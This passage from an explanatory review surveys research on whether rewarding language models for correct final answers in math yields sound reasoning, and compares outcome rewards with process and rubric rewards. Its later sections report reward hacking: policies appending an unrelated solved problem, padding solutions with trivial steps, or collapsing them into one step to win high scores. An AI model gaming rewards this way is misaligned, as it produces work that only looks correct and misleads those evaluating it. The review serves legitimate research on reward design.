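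The smaller experiment also compared two kinds of outcome label, one from checking the final answer and the other from the large model's verdict on whether every step was right. The second worked noticeably better, which suggests that final-answer labels do harm by marking unsound solutions as correct, as well as by failing to locate errors. But Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they did not measure how often those solutions reached a correct answer through wrong reasoning.

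### How often current models do this

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from 8% to 69%, mostly because they use different models, problems and definitions of a flaw. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, uses an automatic judge instructed to count skipped steps as flaws, along with guesses and errors of logic or arithmetic, so a short but correct solution can fail.

The most careful evidence comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 human judges, all with experience at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. When problems with a final answer also required a valid proof, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Where two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, so these figures are reasonably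 reliable. They also show that models with similar answers can differ greatly in their reasoning.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, gave leading models 32 problems on which a small model had reached correct answers only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, but 4 of those answers had flawed reasoning, as did 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose the problems to provoke such errors, so these are not general rates.

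The highest rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers come from small models and automatic scoring. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 solutions from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and classed the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers as flawed. The model with the highest rate may simply have written more steps and so had more chances to make a mistake.

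The severity of the flaws also matters. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined solutions by nemotron-3-super, which got 80% of the problems in a 2026 competition right. Solutions with a correct answer averaged 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered 0.17 fatal, so at most 17% of these solutions had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several. Solutions with a wrong answer averaged 2.31 fatal defects. If the panel is reliable, a wrong answer is a strong sign of bad reasoning, and a correct answer is a decent but imperfect sign of good reasoning.

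### The case for rewarding answers

This connection between answers and reasoning is the basis of a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. For large groups, the expected push is

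$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning},\qquad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha>\beta$, training favours sound reasoning.

This holds even if most of the rewarded solutions are unsound. With $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, 18% of all solutions are sound and rewarded, while 24% are unsound and rewarded. Sound solutions still become more common, because they are rewarded 90% of the time, compared with 42% for the group as a whole.

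However, $\beta$ is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning. A shortcut that gave the correct answer 95% of the time would gain more from training than sound reasoning does. Remembering the answer could be such a shortcut. Mang and colleagues studied "miracle steps", where a correct result appears in the middle of a confused derivation. They made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. That fits memorisation, though they say they have not shown that it is the cause.

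Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on a model with 32 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by a smaller model. Training on final answers improved this measure for every $K$ up to 1,024.

Other results are less favourable. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model on two puzzles whose intermediate solutions a program can check. On a scheduling puzzle, rewarding only the answer improved both the answers and the schedules. On the other, which involves finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning. Its answers became more consistent, but it remained poor at finding the sequence itself. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, on the hardest training problems,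 the reasoning behind correct answers remained poor throughout training.

Training may also change a model's choice of answer more than its ability to recognise mistakes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted errors in solutions and tested whether a simple classifier could detect them from the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter model. The classifier did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, and they found a clear change only at the final answer. A model this small may not be representative, and better reasoning does not necessarily require better detection of planted errors.

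*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow as a power of the sequence's length. The proof assumes that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Tien and colleagues' feeding data presumably do not meet this condition, because the robot almost never moved behind the patient's head.

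### Rewards for the reasoning

Rewarding the reasoning itself can bring gains similar to those that precise timing brought to sound detectors. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a list of criteria for each problem, such as checking that a division is never by zero. They then trained a small reward model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against these criteria. Each solution still gets only one label, but the label depends on all the steps.

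A model trained on this reward solved 62.6% of the problems in a 2024 competition with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts. A model trained on final answers solved 26.7%. When only the final answer had to be correct, the figures were 83.9% and 57.9%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer. Gemini both wrote the criteria and judged the reasoning, which could favour the new method, but a comparison with human judgements found no such bias.

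Labelling single steps takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected over a million step labels and discarded about a quarter of them. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring every step with Gemini would have taken about 200 calls per problem, while writing the criteria took one. Their reward model was also much better than an existing step-level model at spotting flawed reasoning behind correct answers, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

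Researchers have therefore tried to generate labels for steps automatically. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers to estimate, after each step, how likely the solution is to end correctly. If the estimate drops sharply, say from 0.8 to 0.3, the method marks that step as an error. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also uses labels made by a model, but gives each step a percentage instead of marking it right or wrong. AutoPSV's weakness is that its labels still come from final answers. The sentence about two days in a day does not make 12 a less likely answer, so the estimate might not drop there.

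Newer methods can work without known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that rewarding the policy with a model trained on such labels gave better results than rewarding correct final answers. But some versions failed in the way Tien and colleagues' robots did, because the policy found solutions that earned a high reward without being good. In one version, the policy tried and failed to solve the problem, then appended a different problem with its solution, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks.

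Other failures came from how the step scores were combined. If part of the reward is the average step score, the policy can raise it by adding trivial correct steps. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 75%, but adding 16 correct ones raises the average to 95%. ScalePRM found that the number of steps grew steadily under such a reward. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did when choosing among solutions, instead favours fewer steps. Twenty steps that each have a 98% chance of being right give a product of 67%, so a single step with a score of 90% does better.

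*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels with one trained without human labels. Policies learned to exploit both, though exploiting the second took considerably longer. When the second model's labels replaced the human ones on the same solutions, the policy learned to put its whole solution into one long step. Human labels therefore don't prevent exploitation by themselves, because the policy exploits the errors of the reward model trained on them.

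*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit, because they rely on known answers, and step rewards as better at locating errors. Checking the final answer works however unusual the solution is, but ignores the reasoning. Learned step rewards do cover the reasoning, though they become unreliable when the policy produces solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on.

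Formal proof languages such as Lean avoid this choice where they apply, because a program checks every step exactly. However, Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that on a set of university-level competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many as the best model that wrote formal proofs.
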